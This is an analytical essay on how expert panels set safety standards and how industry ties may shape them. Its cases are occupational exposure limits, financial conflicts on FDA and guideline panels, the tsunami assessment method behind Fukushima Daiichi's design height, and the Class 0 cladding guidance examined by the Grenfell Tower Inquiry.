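In *But They Are Not Thresholds*, Roach and Rappaport (1990) checked the limits against the studies the committee had cited for them. For the 1976 limits, they used the cited studies of human exposure that reported both the concentration and the number of people affected. In these studies, 17 per cent of the people exposed at or below the limit had suffered adverse effects. In the studies cited for the 1986 limits, the figure was 14 per cent.

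For butyl alcohol, a solvent, the limit in 1976 was 50 parts per million. In the cited experiment, all ten volunteers reported throat irritation at that concentration, and most reported irritation in the eyes, nose and throat at half of it. For benzene, the committee thought 25 parts per million low enough to prevent "serious blood changes", but a study it cited had found reduced haemoglobin in six of 47 workers exposed to an average of 18 parts per million. The committee may have known this and considered the changes not serious, which would be a judgement about acceptable harm rather than a factual error.

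One group of 1,182 workers exposed to the explosive tetryl, 50 of whom had suffered effects, makes up over two-fifths of the people in the 1976 calculation. Excluding that group raises the share of people affected from 17 to 27 per cent. However, researchers tend to study workplaces where people have complained, so the published studies probably overstate how often workers in general are harmed.

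Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits correlated with the concentrations measured in the cited studies. The concentrations accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in the 1976 limits and 61 per cent in the 1986 limits. They inferred that the committee had set limits at levels industry could already achieve. But employers tend to keep more dangerous chemicals at lower concentrations, and a committee concerned only with health would also set lower limits for those chemicals. This would produce the correlation without any concession to industry. The rate of harm at or below the limits is therefore better evidence against the committee's definition than this correlation is.

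The committee's leaders defended their work. Stokinger wrote in 1988 that in more than 40 years there had been no case of serious health effects where exposures stayed at or below the limits. The chairman at the time, Ernest Mastromatteo, described the limits as health-based recommendations and said that some unusually susceptible workers might not be protected. Roach and Rappaport reply that an effect in one worker out of six or seven is hard to attribute to unusual susceptibility. They also ask whether the earlier limits had protected workers, given that the committee later cut the limit for benzene from 100 parts per million to 10 and the limit for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5.

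Stokinger had a better argument on the use of company data. Before 1971 no federal agency regulated American workplace hazards generally, and companies had developed most of the information on exposure and illness, so a committee that refused their data would often have had no evidence to use. He had called the chemical industry's contributions "pathetic" and pressed for more.

### Women, standards and accidental deaths

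The Standards Council of Canada compared countries and found that greater participation in standardisation was associated with fewer accidental deaths among men but not among women. Women hold a minority of seats on standards committees, so one possible explanation is that the committees write standards that suit men's bodies and work.

A correlation between countries can't show what any one panel did. Suppose men's accidental deaths mostly involve vehicles, machinery and building sites, which many standards cover, and women's mostly involve falls in old age, which few standards cover. More standardisation would then go with fewer accidental deaths among men even if women held half the seats on every committee. Countries that take part in more standards work also tend to be richer and have better hospitals.

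Counting women in each country wouldn't solve the problem, because women could hold half the seats nationally without any committee being mixed. This would happen if a country had ten committees of equal size, five all women and five all men. A convincing study would follow individual standards, recording, for example, who sat on the panel for a car seat belt, what body size they assumed, and how injuries to women and men changed after the panel's membership changed.

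### Disclosure as a measure of independence

Nearly all the studies of financial ties count the ties that people disclosed, and 11 of the 21 in Nejstgaard's review relied entirely on disclosures in the documents themselves. These counts depend on what people are required to disclose as well as on the ties they have. After the FDA changed its disclosure rules in 2002, members almost always reported the type and value of their ties, but the share of ties for which they named the competitor fell from 54 per cent to 1 per cent because the new rules didn't require the name.

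Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues (2013), in *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, checked 45 Danish guidelines' authors against a public register. They found that 53 per cent of the authors had ties and that 43 of the guidelines had at least one such author. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a 2019 review in which 32 per cent of guideline authors had undisclosed financial ties.

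Hidden ties usually make the effect of ties on votes look smaller than it is. Suppose that 40 of 100 voters have ties, and that 70 per cent of them favour a drug, compared with 60 per cent of the rest. If half of those with ties hide them, a researcher will count 20 people as having no ties when they do, and the measured gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5. It will shrink further if the people who hide their ties are the most biased.

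Panel members can also be tied to industry through an organisation. Drug committees reserve seats for patients and consumers, partly to broaden the range of views, but companies fund many of the groups these representatives belong to. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, set out to measure how common such ties are, and note that the FDA has paid less attention to them than to scientists' ties. In the Searle institute's data, 86 per cent of patient representatives with declared ties voted for approval, compared with 68 per cent of those without. The institute calls the difference significant, although its p-value of 0.08 is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

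Even accurate disclosure may change little. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* identified 41 organisations that required most members of a guideline panel to be free of conflicts. Twenty-five of them had still published a guideline for which most panel members disclosed ties to companies. Outsiders also need to know how an agency judges the ties disclosed to it, and in 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that the FDA make this public.

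### Expertise and the adopted text

Excluding people with ties can reduce a committee's expertise. An independent review for the FDA concluded that committees without any conflicts might be unfeasible in some fields, according to The Tan Sheet's *Advisory Committees Free Of Conflicts May Be Unfeasible, FDA Review Says*. No cardiologist took part when one committee considered whether a diabetes drug harmed the heart, partly because its only cardiologist had a conflict of interest. Lurie's team responds that seven of the 16 committees it studied kept their rate of conflicts at or below 20 per cent, although that may have been easier in some fields.

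As in the medical experiments, a tendency among members with ties to vote one way could reflect bias or better knowledge. None of these voting studies measured which votes were right, for example by checking whether the drug later proved unsafe, though the Searle institute planned to develop a benchmark in a later phase.

An agency's final decision can also differ from its committee's vote. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that from 2010 to 2021 the FDA followed its committees' advice in most cases, and that when they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one favouring approval. A study of votes alone would miss any bias introduced in the agency's final decision.

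In a standards body, the larger omission from studies of votes is the drafting beforehand. An engineer might persuade the group to drop a hazard from the first draft and then vote the same way as everyone else. To measure her influence, a researcher would need the successive drafts and the comments on them. The European Commission has resisted releasing this kind of record for the AI standards.

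## The tsunami standard used at Fukushima

Accident inquiries sometimes make public the drafting records that a standards body would otherwise keep private. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in north-eastern Japan and cut its power, and reactor cores melted. Four inquiries, including one set up by Japan's parliament, the Diet, examined how the operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had chosen the tsunami it prepared for. The Science Council of Japan's *我が国の原子力発電所の津波対策* (2019), a report on tsunami precautions before the accident, combines the inquiries' chronologies with later disclosures.

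In 2011 TEPCO's design tsunami height for Fukushima Daiichi was 6.1 metres above the local harbour datum, which lies about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay. Measured from the same datum, the ground at reactors 1 to 4 is at 10 metres, and the water around them reached 14 to 15 metres. TEPCO had calculated the 6.1 metres with a method that the Japan Society of Civil Engineers, a professional association, published in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002).

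### A panel commissioned by the power companies

Before 2002, Japan's nuclear safety guideline required designers to consider tsunamis but gave no method for choosing which tsunami to design for. In 1999 the power companies commissioned the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to develop a systematic method, according to Takehiko Ono (小野, 2012), who was the society's president when the accident inquiries published their reports. The society formed a subcommittee of academics and power company engineers under Nobuo Shuto of Tohoku University, which deliberated for two years. Takashi Soeda (添田, 2015), a writer critical of the industry, reports in *電力業界が地震リスク評価に干渉した4つの事例* that the companies paid all of the subcommittee's costs, which he puts at about 200 million yen.

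Published accounts differ on how many seats the industry held. Soeda writes that it held a majority. Japan Press Weekly's *Power industry formulated tsunami guidelines for N-plants* (2011) counts 12 of 41 members from power companies, including three TEPCO employees and four from a TEPCO subsidiary. The method's English edition lists 51 people (a chair, 35 members and 15 secretaries) but not their employers.

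The society's *委員構成* (2012) is a surviving list of committee members and their employers from December 2012. It is ten years too late to establish who sat on the original panel, but it shows how much the count of industry members depends on the definition of "industry".

| Who counts as industry | Chair, chief secretary and members (28) | Everyone except observers (39) |
|---|---|---|
| Power companies only | 11 | 13 |
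| Also TEPCO's engineering subsidiary | 12 | 15 |
| Also the electricity industry's research institute | 14 | 19 |

The industry's share of the same list ranges from a third to a half. These counts exclude the five private consultants, whose firms may have had power companies as clients.

Fifteen of the original 51 names reappear in 2012. Of the seven who had been chair or ordinary members, six had university posts or titles and one worked for the nuclear regulator. All eight former secretaries worked for the industry's research institute, TEPCO's engineering subsidiary or private consultancies. Although some could have changed jobs over those ten years, academics may have filled many of the members' seats while people closer to the industry prepared much of the work.

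### From an old earthquake to a design height

The subcommittee covered only tsunamis caused directly by movement on an undersea fault. It left out volcanoes and meteorites because they cause tsunamis less often, and it treated landslides as already reflected in the heights of past tsunamis. It also dealt only with water level, not with the force of a wave or the debris it carries.

An engineer using the method represents an earthquake as a rectangular fault of length $L$ and width $W$, whose two sides slip past each other by a distance $D$. The size of the earthquake follows from

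$$M_0 = \mu L W D, \qquad \log_{10} M_0 = 1.5\,M_w + 9.1,$$

where $\mu$ is the rigidity of the rock, $M_0$ is the seismic moment in newton metres and $M_w$ is the magnitude. The subcommittee's model of an 1896 earthquake off Sanriku, the coast north of Fukushima, is 210 kilometres long and 50 wide, with a slip of 9.7 metres. That gives a magnitude of 8.3. A computer then simulates the wave from the movement of the seabed to its arrival at the plant.

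The calculation has four main steps:

1. Find the past tsunamis that affected the site most, and adjust their fault models until the computed heights match the recorded ones.
2. Divide the surrounding sea into source areas, and give each an earthquake at least as large as the one behind its largest recorded tsunami.
3. Vary the position, depth, direction and angles of each fault within reasonable limits, and keep the versions that produce the highest and lowest water at the plant.
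4. Add the mean high tide to the highest level, and check that the design tsunami exceeds every past one at the site.

For the first step, the subcommittee compared recorded and computed heights by taking their ratio at each point on the coast. The geometric mean of these ratios had to be between 0.95 and 1.05, and their geometric standard deviation had to be below 1.45. If the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a model at that limit is off by a factor of more than 1.45 at about a third of the points.

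The third step supplies the safety margin. Testing every combination of three values for five fault properties would take 243 simulations, so the subcommittee told engineers to settle the most influential properties first. The resulting design heights were, on average, twice those of recorded tsunamis. But engineers did not vary the magnitude directly, so the largest earthquake in each area remained the one they had chosen in the second step.

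### No large earthquake at the trench off Fukushima

The society's subcommittee reasoned that on coasts with repeated earthquakes along tectonic plate boundaries, the "largest earthquake/tsunami in each tsunami source region would have already occurred". The Fukushima figure depended on this assumption and on how small the regions were.

The subcommittee started from a 1991 map that divided the seabed into fairly large blocks. It noted that earthquakes of a given size and type had not occurred throughout each block, so it let engineers place sources in smaller areas where they had. Its reference table covers earthquakes from 1677 to 1978 along the Japan Trench (the deep boundary off the Pacific coast) and the neighbouring southern Kurile Trench. The 1896 earthquake was a "tsunami earthquake", in which the fault slips slowly near the trench and raises a large wave with little shaking. The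 table also includes a large 1677 earthquake farther south, but the method has no reference source along the trench off Fukushima.

TEPCO applied the method in 2002 and obtained a maximum wave height of 5.7 metres, from a source off Fukushima. The reference model for a 1938 earthquake in that area has a slip of 2.3 metres, less than a quarter of the slip in the 1896 model.

The Science Council, citing the Diet commission and the subcommittee's minutes, writes that the subcommittee excluded tsunami earthquakes in January 2001. However, the published method includes the 1896 tsunami earthquake. The subcommittee left out the possibility of a similar earthquake in the part of the trench that had no record of one.

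### The evidence for a larger wave

In 1997, seven government agencies drew up guidance instructing coastal planners to plan for the higher of two tsunamis: the largest well-documented one in the past, and the one that would follow the largest earthquake conceivable on current knowledge. Soeda reports that the agencies assumed a tsunami earthquake could happen anywhere along the Japan Trench, which gave a height of about 8.6 metres at Fukushima Daiichi. TEPCO's own calculation, using government fault models from the same period, gave 4.7 to 4.8 metres. The two figures must come from different calculations, and the Science Council's chronology includes only TEPCO's.

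Soeda also quotes a July 1997 letter in which the power companies' federation asked the national energy agency to avoid publishing figures for the largest tsunami, saying they would confuse the public. If the quotation is accurate, the industry knew before the subcommittee existed that an assumption about the largest possible earthquake could be expensive.

A 1999 map by another government agency and the Japan Weather Association also appears to show water over the site of reactors 1 to 4. But people discovered this only after the accident, when they enlarged the map and placed the plant's layout over it. The Science Council regards the map as a worked example for local governments rather than a forecast for the plant.

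In July 2002, five months after the society published its method, the government's Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion concluded that a tsunami earthquake of about magnitude 8.2 could occur anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, near Tokyo. This contradicted the subcommittee, which had assumed that such earthquakes would not occur in the part of the trench with no record of them. The headquarters did not supply a fault model for that part, however, so an engineer who accepted its conclusion still had to decide what earthquake to simulate.

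Geologists had found a different kind of evidence in sand left by past tsunamis. In 1986 a professor at Tohoku University reported tsunami sand on the Sendai plain, north of Fukushima, and a 1990 study estimated how far the Jogan tsunami of 869 had reached there. In 2001 researchers reported Jogan sand in Soma, about 50 kilometres north of the plant. Surveys around 2008 found traces of five large tsunamis at Namie, much closer to the plant, and in 2010 researchers estimated that such tsunamis occurred roughly 450 to 800 years apart.

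The subcommittee's table leaves out the Jogan earthquake. Its earliest entry came 325 years before the method appeared. If Jogan-sized tsunamis strike independently with a yearly chance of 1 in 800, the probability that 325 years contain none is

$$(1-1/800)^{325} \approx 0.67.$$

At 1 in 450, the probability that a record of that length would miss such a tsunami is still 0.49. The record was therefore about as likely to miss one as to include one, or more likely to miss it.

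### TEPCO's calculation of 15.7 metres

In early 2008 TEPCO asked an expert about the headquarters' view. According to the Diet commission, the expert replied that nobody could rule out a large earthquake at the trench off Fukushima, so TEPCO should take it into account. TEPCO then moved a fault model of the 1896 earthquake south and simulated the resulting tsunami.

| Basis of the estimate | Height at Fukushima Daiichi (metres) |
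|---|---|
| Licence of 1966, from the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.1 |
| The society's method, 2002 | 5.7 |
| Fukushima Prefecture's flood map, 2007 | about 5 |
| 1896 earthquake moved south, 2008 | 8.4 to 10.2 at the seawater intakes; up to 15.7 on land |
| Jogan earthquake, 2008 | 8.9 to 9.2 at the intakes |
| The society's method with newer seabed and tide data, 2009 | 6.1 |

The 15.7-metre estimate applied to the southern edge of the site. Water would have flowed around from there and stood 2.6 metres deep at reactor 4. Better data on the seabed and tides changed the society's figure by 0.4 metres, while changing the assumed location of one fault raised the highest estimated water level by 10 metres.

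In 2006 TEPCO told the regulator that water one metre above the ground at reactor 5 would disable the plant's electrical equipment. At a meeting in July 2008, its staff heard that a breakwater would take four years and cost tens of billions of yen. In 2009 the company asked the society to work out a suitable fault model, with an answer due in October 2012. TEPCO gave the regulator the 15.7-metre result on 7 March 2011, four days before the tsunami.

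Defences designed around that result might still have failed. In the simulation, much of the water came round from the south, but the real wave also came over the front of the site, as Yoshida, Matsuoka and colleagues (2017) point out in *福島第一原子力発電所事故以前の津波高さに関する検討経緯*. They argue that TEPCO needed to prepare for flooding inside the plant as well as build barriers to keep the sea out. The simulation was still a clear reason to make those preparations.

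### Who argued for the assumptions

The drafting record is clearest on the safety factor, a number by which engineers would multiply the calculated tsunami height. The trade ministry had already asked the companies what a tsunami twice the calculated height would do. In 2000 TEPCO answered that it would reach 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi and that the seawater pumps would stop working at 6 metres.

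The Science Council reproduces the government inquiry's account of the subcommittee's meeting in January 2001. The proposed factor was 1.0, which would add nothing to the computed tsunami heights, because these were already about twice the recorded heights and exceeded roughly 98 per cent of them. Someone asked whether the subcommittee should allow for a tsunami higher than the estimate. The secretaries replied that plant operators should think about how to respond to one, but asked the members to consider whether the estimate was a reasonable maximum for engineering purposes. Shuto, the chair, accepted 1.0 for the time being and left room to revise it.

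The 98 per cent figure came from comparing the method's results with past tsunamis, the same kind of evidence used to determine the sources, so the comparison couldn't reveal a source that was missing from the record. The figure was a good reason to trust the method only on coasts where the largest earthquake had already happened and been recorded.

According to Soeda, researchers on the subcommittee have testified that the power companies would not accept a safety factor. If they are right, the companies' engineers influenced the standard's safety margin as well as supplying practical knowledge. A factor of 2 would have raised TEPCO's figure from 5.7 to 11.4 metres, above the ground at reactors 1 to 4. A factor of 1.5 would have raised it to about 8.6 metres, high enough to threaten the pumps but not to flood the site.

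The Science Council dates the decision to leave out the earthquake at the trench but does not name anyone who argued for it. Inexperience with earthquakes is unlikely to explain the decision, because the subcommittee's members included Kenji Satake, a seismologist who later led the modelling of the Jogan tsunami. Koji Minoura, who reported the sand on the Sendai plain, was not among the 51. A geologist in his field could have pressed the subcommittee to count sand as part of the record, although Minoura's findings had already been in print for a decade.

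By 2009, lack of knowledge could no longer explain the standard's assumptions. The society published the minutes of that November's meeting without speakers' names (土木学会, 2009). They include a comment that sand deposits showed tsunamis like Jogan recurring about every thousand years, and a request that the subcommittee reflect what government bodies had concluded since 2002. The minutes record no objection, but the work was to take almost three more years. TEPCO had in effect referred its most expensive safety question to a slow committee that included its own employees.

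### The panel that should have checked the method

A second panel could have corrected the omission. From 2001 to 2006, a committee of the government's Nuclear Safety Commission revised the guideline for earthquake-resistant design of nuclear plants. The government inquiry found that the committee had no specialist in tsunamis or coastal engineering.

The new guideline required operators to prepare for tsunamis that were extremely rare but possible. The committee clarified what "extremely rare but possible" meant for ground shaking, by stating how recently a fault must have moved to count as active, but not for tsunamis. According to the same inquiry, the text on tsunamis in the regulator's subsequent instructions for rechecking existing plants closely resembled the society's method. The regulator dealt with shaking first and put tsunamis off to the final reports, which were still outstanding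 in 2011.

In this case, the gap in expertise matches a gap in the text, which reviewers filled by borrowing from the panel whose work they might have questioned. Ties to industry may have mattered on this committee too. Soeda quotes industry documents about supporting a member who was to argue for using a shorter period to decide which faults were active. But his example concerns shaking and does not explain the gap on tsunamis.

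### The same method at four plants

The 2011 tsunami tested the method at several plants at once. The heights in this table come from the Science Council and are measured from each site's own datum.

| Plant | Estimate by the society's method, 2002 (metres) | Ground level | Water in 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onagawa | 13.6 | 14.8 | 13 |
| Fukushima Daiichi, reactors 1–4 | 5.7 | 10 | up to 17 |
| Fukushima Daini | 5.2 | 12 | up to 15.4 |
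| Tokai No. 2 | 5.8 | 8.9 | up to 6.2 |

The comparison is rough because the Onagawa figure is the height of the tsunami and the others are the highest flood levels on site. The estimates were within a metre of the actual figures at Onagawa and Tokai No. 2 but more than 10 metres too low at both Fukushima plants. The highest wave computed for Onagawa came from off Sanriku, where the method allowed for a very large earthquake because historical records include one.

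A general preference for low numbers would probably have lowered the Onagawa estimate as well, so the pattern fits reliance on recorded earthquakes better. It does not rule out influence from the companies, because a high estimate at Onagawa cost its owner nothing. That plant already stood above 13.6 metres, whereas any estimate over 10 metres at Fukushima Daiichi would have implied flooding at the site.

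### The society's defence

The society answered its critics twice, first in May 2011 through its president, Kenji Sakata (阪田, 2011), in *土木学会原子力土木委員会津波評価部会策定の報告書「原子力発電所の津波評価技術」について*. Newspapers and websites had claimed that the panel could not have been neutral because power companies and their associates filled most of the seats. Sakata objected that these critics attacked the membership without discussing the content.

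He wrote that the company members were specialists responsible for the safety of nuclear plants. They had taken part as practitioners, to examine the values and precautions that planning and design require, not to make demands as the industry's clients. He said the report rested on a comprehensive survey of past tsunamis and set out an objective, systematic procedure, from choosing the source to setting the design height. He argued that this prevented interests from influencing the standard, and that the suspicion that the industry had written rules to suit itself was groundless.

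Ono replied to the inquiries' reports in August 2012. He repeated the point about practical knowledge and made several others:

- The International Atomic Energy Agency and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had cited the method, which made it internationally recognised.
- No systematic technique of this kind had existed anywhere in the world when the work began.
- The method did not by itself produce a height for any plant. Its users had to set the earthquake source and the shape of the seabed from the latest knowledge and then run the calculation.
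- The subcommittee had gone on to study the probability of tsunamis, had published the results in 2011, and would revise the method with other societies.

Sakata's claim about practical knowledge is plausible. For example, the method covers the lowest water level as well as the highest because a plant must be able to draw in seawater when the sea retreats, which an engineer who runs a plant is unlikely to overlook. His claim that interests could not influence the method is much weaker. Interests could hardly affect the wave equations, but the size of the source areas and the safety factor were judgements about how much uncertainty to accept, and stricter choices would cost the companies money.

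Foreign organizations could reasonably adopt the simulation technique without examining the table of Japanese earthquakes. Their citations support the part of the method that worked at Onagawa, but provide little evidence about the trench off Fukushima.

Ono's point about updating the sources is the strongest, because one company did so. Ibaraki Prefecture published a tsunami forecast in 2007 that exceeded the estimate for Tokai No. 2, and the plant's owner began raising the wall around its seawater pumps to 7 metres. The water rose to 6.2 metres in 2011, above the 2002 estimate, and the Science Council credits the wall with preventing an accident. But updating depended on companies that had to pay for any extra protection the new findings called for. The Science Council also faults the method for lacking a way to incorporate new findings about sources quickly, and judges that operators should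 have designed for a tsunami from the trench off Fukushima.

### A government council made the same choice

A panel outside the power companies' control also left out the earthquake, which is evidence against attributing the omission to ties with those companies. The panel belonged to the Central Disaster Management Council, a government body chaired by the prime minister, and considered only zones with a record of large earthquakes. The Science Council confirms that the 2006 report omitted both the Jogan tsunami and the headquarters' tsunami earthquake.

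Yoshida and colleagues infer that the council left out the earthquake because the headquarters had provided no reliable fault model for it. In their view, Japanese tsunami planning generally covered only events with plentiful data, and TEPCO had taken the measures this approach required. In its final report, the same Science Council group was more critical, concluding that TEPCO had failed to add layers of protection although it knew both the 15.7-metre result and the effects of a flood.

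The council's decision is good evidence that experts and officials could make this assumption without working for a power company, but weaker evidence that the companies' ties had no effect on the society's method. The council decided four years after the method appeared, when engineers already used it widely, so its choice was not fully independent. The council was also planning for whole coastlines, where moving towns or building walls against a very rare wave may cost more than people will accept. The same omission is harder to defend for a nuclear plant, which has fewer buildings to protect and far worse consequences if protection fails.

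The industry also had access to government bodies. On 3 March 2011 TEPCO saw a draft of the headquarters' updated earthquake assessment and asked for changes to wording that could suggest earthquakes like Jogan recur. According to Soeda, an official then drafted a sentence saying that the data were insufficient to decide. However, Soeda gives no example of the companies lobbying the disaster council.

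The agreement between public and private estimates also misled people. In 2007 TEPCO was reassured because Fukushima Prefecture's estimate of about 5 metres was lower than its own estimate of 5.7 metres. But the prefecture had used the tsunamis chosen by the disaster council, which excluded the same earthquake that TEPCO's estimate did. The two estimates therefore shared an error, and the prefecture's added little information about the trench.

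The headquarters better illustrates what a different panel might have contributed. It allowed for the earthquake that the other two left out, and TEPCO's simulation of that earthquake showed water on the site. But the headquarters also underestimated the danger. It had considered a magnitude 8.2 earthquake possible, while the 2011 earthquake had a magnitude of 9.0 and a seismic moment about 16 times as large.

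On this evidence, a shared habit of relying on recorded earthquakes explains the 2002 assumption better than the companies' seats on the panel do. Those seats more plausibly explain the missing safety factor and the slow response after 2002, when contrary evidence was available and the cost of accepting it was known.

### The 2016 revision

After the accident, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a new edition, *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016). In the preface, Kyuichi Maruyama, chair of the society's nuclear civil engineering committee, acknowledges that engineers and researchers failed to estimate the scale of the earthquake and tsunami. He explains that the drafters of the 2002 edition used the largest recorded tsunami as their benchmark and expected others to add new knowledge as it appeared. Not enough had been added by the time of the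 2011 tsunami.

The new edition adds methods for estimating how often a tsunami of each height will occur, so analysts can consider an earthquake without first declaring it certain or impossible. It also covers tsunamis not caused by earthquakes, and the effects of wave force, moving sand and floating debris, most of which the original subcommittee had set aside. According to the new edition, assessing those effects on a plant requires nuclear, mechanical and electrical specialists as well as civil engineers.

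Users still choose the conditions for each site. The society states that its examples represent neither the largest possible tsunami nor a minimum requirement, and that users are responsible for any harm from using its methods. The law has changed more than the method. Since 2013, Japanese regulation has required existing plants to meet standards that reflect the latest knowledge, so an operator's duty to act on a new finding no longer depends on the society revising its text.

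## What inquiries found in building and dam safety

In England, as in Japan, an official safety assumption persisted despite evidence against it. On 14 June 2017, a kitchen fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, spread up the outside of the building and killed 72 people, 18 of them children, according to the UK government's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry Phase 2 Report Government Response*. A recent refurbishment had covered the tower in panels with two aluminium skins and a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) names no single cause. The Inquiry examined manufacturers, the tower's managers, the firms that refurbished it, the fire brigade, and the officials and scientists behind the national fire guidance.

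### What the fire guidance assumed

Since 1985 English building regulations have set goals, such as making external walls resist the spread of fire, without prescribing methods. The government's Approved Document B describes ways to meet the fire safety goals. Builders do not have to follow it, but under the Building Act 1984 anyone accused of breaking the regulations can cite compliance with it in their defence. Designers and building inspectors came to treat the guidance as the rule, so the people who wrote it were in effect a drafting panel.

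The guidance relied on compartmentation, in which fire-resisting walls and floors divide a block so that a fire in one flat should stay there while firefighters put it out. Compartmentation fails if the fire leaves through a window, climbs the cladding and enters the flats above. The Inquiry now calls effective compartmentation "a questionable assumption" because of new materials and the practice of adding cladding to old buildings.

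The guidance also treated a rating called Class 0 as adequate for the surface of cladding on tall buildings. A product could earn the rating by passing two laboratory tests. In one, a radiant heater stands at the end of a sample, and flame must not travel more than 165 millimetres along it in ten minutes. In the other, a technician heats a sample 225 millimetres square in a small chamber and compares the temperature of the escaping gases with the temperature recorded for a board that does not burn. The differences add up to an index, which must not exceed 12.

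These tests suit room linings. Anthony Burd, a former official, could not explain to the Inquiry why anyone had thought the rating appropriate for the outside of a building. The chamber test is particularly unsuited to panels like Grenfell's, because the aluminium can shield the plastic from the flame. The plastic then melts and flows away without igniting, and the panel scores well.

The 1976 regulations required a surface to meet the standard together with any material bonded to it. The 1985 guidance left out this requirement, so a reader could conclude that a panel with a combustible core met the standard as long as its surface did.

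### Two fires, ten tests and a parliamentary committee

In April 1991, a fire spread up the full height of Knowsley Heights, an eleven-storey block near Liverpool with Class 0 cladding panels made of glass-reinforced plastic. Nobody died. Investigators from the Building Research Establishment (BRE), then a government laboratory, concentrated on the lack of cavity barriers, which block the gap behind cladding. Their report did not discuss whether the panels could burn. The Inquiry thinks the investigators probably confused Class 0 with "non-combustible", a much stricter description, which would explain the omission. It inferred this from old documents and one investigator's limited memory.

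The department responsible for the guidance had also funded the cladding at Knowsley Heights, under a programme to improve public housing. A note written six days after the fire records a request from the department's press office "to play down the issue of the fire". The note shows that the department wanted to avoid attention, but it does not show that anyone interfered with BRE's investigation. In 1992 the department strengthened the guidance on cavity barriers and kept Class 0.

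In 1994 Raymond Connolly, a BRE scientist, reported on tests of ten complete cladding systems of the kinds then in use, mounted on a rig nine metres high. In the second test, which used Class 0 sheeting and no barriers, flames reached roof level 15 minutes after ignition. Eight of the ten systems had the same sheeting, and the fire often spread to the top of the rig. Connolly concluded that the small-scale tests behind Class 0 did not reflect the hazard of a full-scale system, but he saw no need for urgent action. He expected BRE to develop a full-scale test and the department to make it compulsory for tall buildings.

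A fire at Garnock Court, a 14-storey block in Scotland, killed one resident in June 1999. BRE tested the panels and found that they would probably never have achieved Class 0. It told the local council, but the report it sent to the department in August 2000 did not mention Class 0. The Inquiry concluded that someone had probably left this out deliberately, but it could not establish who or why.

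Meanwhile a parliamentary committee had held its own investigation. Its members did not think that most cladding in use posed a serious threat, but they thought the risk should be reduced without waiting for a fire that killed many people. In December 1999 they recommended that every cladding system be either entirely non-combustible or proven acceptable in a full-scale test.

The department kept Class 0 in its 2000 guidance and mentioned the full-scale test as an alternative. Officials told the minister, Nick Raynsford, that none of the committee's recommendations was substantial, and their written advice left out the committee's view that untested systems should be non-combustible. Almost six years after Connolly's findings were published, Raynsford replied to the committee that the department's review had produced no suggestion that the existing guidance was insufficient.

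Later revisions did not correct the assumption. In 2002 a working party agreed only to add European test ratings, not to reconsider the technical guidance. Until 2006 the guidance included a warning that combustible materials could be dangerous in tall buildings even where cladding met the recommended rating. The 2006 edition kept a general warning but removed the reference to cladding that met the rating.

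### How BRE set the pass mark

The full-scale test that BRE developed from Connolly's work became a British Standard, BS 8414. In the test, a large wood fire burns in an opening at the foot of a clad wall at least eight metres high. Timing starts when sensors 2.5 metres above the opening reach 200°C. The cladding fails if the temperature at sensors 5 metres above the opening rises by more than 600°C for at least 30 seconds within the next 15 minutes.

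Sarah Colwell, one of the scientists who developed the test, could not give the Inquiry a precise basis for these numbers. She said the authors had worked towards a consensus and that people involved in such testing generally accepted the result. Connolly vaguely remembered calculating that a vertical spread of 2.5 metres in 15 minutes was acceptable. The Inquiry had the impression that the criteria had emerged from discussion, without specific data or calculations.

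At Connolly's rate, a fire would take about two and a half hours to climb ten storeys. An evacuation specialist could have asked whether residents on the upper floors would get out in that time. BRE did consult the department and other interested bodies. But later reviewers cannot easily question an agreed pass mark if nobody records the reasons for it.

### A small group with overlapping roles

The same few people worked on the fire investigations, the test and the guidance.

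| Person | Employer | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Penny Morgan | BRE | Investigated the fires at Knowsley Heights and Garnock Court |
| Brian Martin | BRE, with about half his time at the department | Helped investigate Garnock Court, advised on Approved Document B and drafted the revised BRE guide to cladding |
| Sarah Colwell | BRE | Helped develop the full-scale test and led the revision of the guide |
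| Deborah Smith | BRE | Supervised the revision |
| Anthony Burd | The department | Received BRE's reports on Garnock Court and on the revision |

The revised guide contained the pass mark for the full-scale test, so Martin and Colwell helped write both the pass mark and the official advice on when it mattered.

The clearest finding about membership concerns Martin, who had been a carpenter, a site manager and a building control officer, and had no qualification in fire engineering. From 1999 to 2008 he divided his time between BRE and the department. The Inquiry could not tell whether anyone had recognised the risk that the department's interests would influence BRE's advice. It established a conflict of interest but did not show that the conflict changed the advice. Martin denied that either organisation had ordered the removal of the references to Class 0.

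BRE already had the best evidence against Class 0, so a shortage of expertise does not fully explain the guidance. Several of its scientists told the Inquiry that they considered the rating inadequate for tall buildings. Martin considered it a reasonable control and said he had never seen Connolly's report. Another fire scientist at BRE would have made little difference unless the person advising on the guidance had read that scientist's work.

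BRE's commercial interests are not a convincing explanation either. It became a commercial organisation in 1997, and when Grenfell Tower burned it was the only British laboratory accredited to run the full-scale test. It would probably have earned more if the department had made that test compulsory. The department had a stronger reason to keep the rule unchanged, because a stricter one could have raised doubts about blocks clad under its own programme.

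The parliamentary committee provides the best evidence that different reviewers might have changed the assumption. Its members weren't fire scientists, but they proposed a much stricter rule within about six months of the Garnock Court fire. They relied partly on BRE's evidence, so they were not an independent source of data, but they had no responsibility for the existing guidance. They also had no power to change it, and neither would new members of an advisory body.

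Under the committee's rule, panels with a polyethylene core would have needed to pass a full-scale test. The rule might not have prevented the disaster, because the panels at Garnock Court had failed even the weaker standard and the department did not investigate whether other buildings had the same problem. The government has since banned panels with unmodified polyethylene cores on buildings of any height.

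### Recommendation 9

The Inquiry recommended that the membership of bodies advising on the guidance should, "as far as possible", include academics as well as people with practical experience, among them fire engineers, and "extend beyond those who have served on similar bodies in the past".

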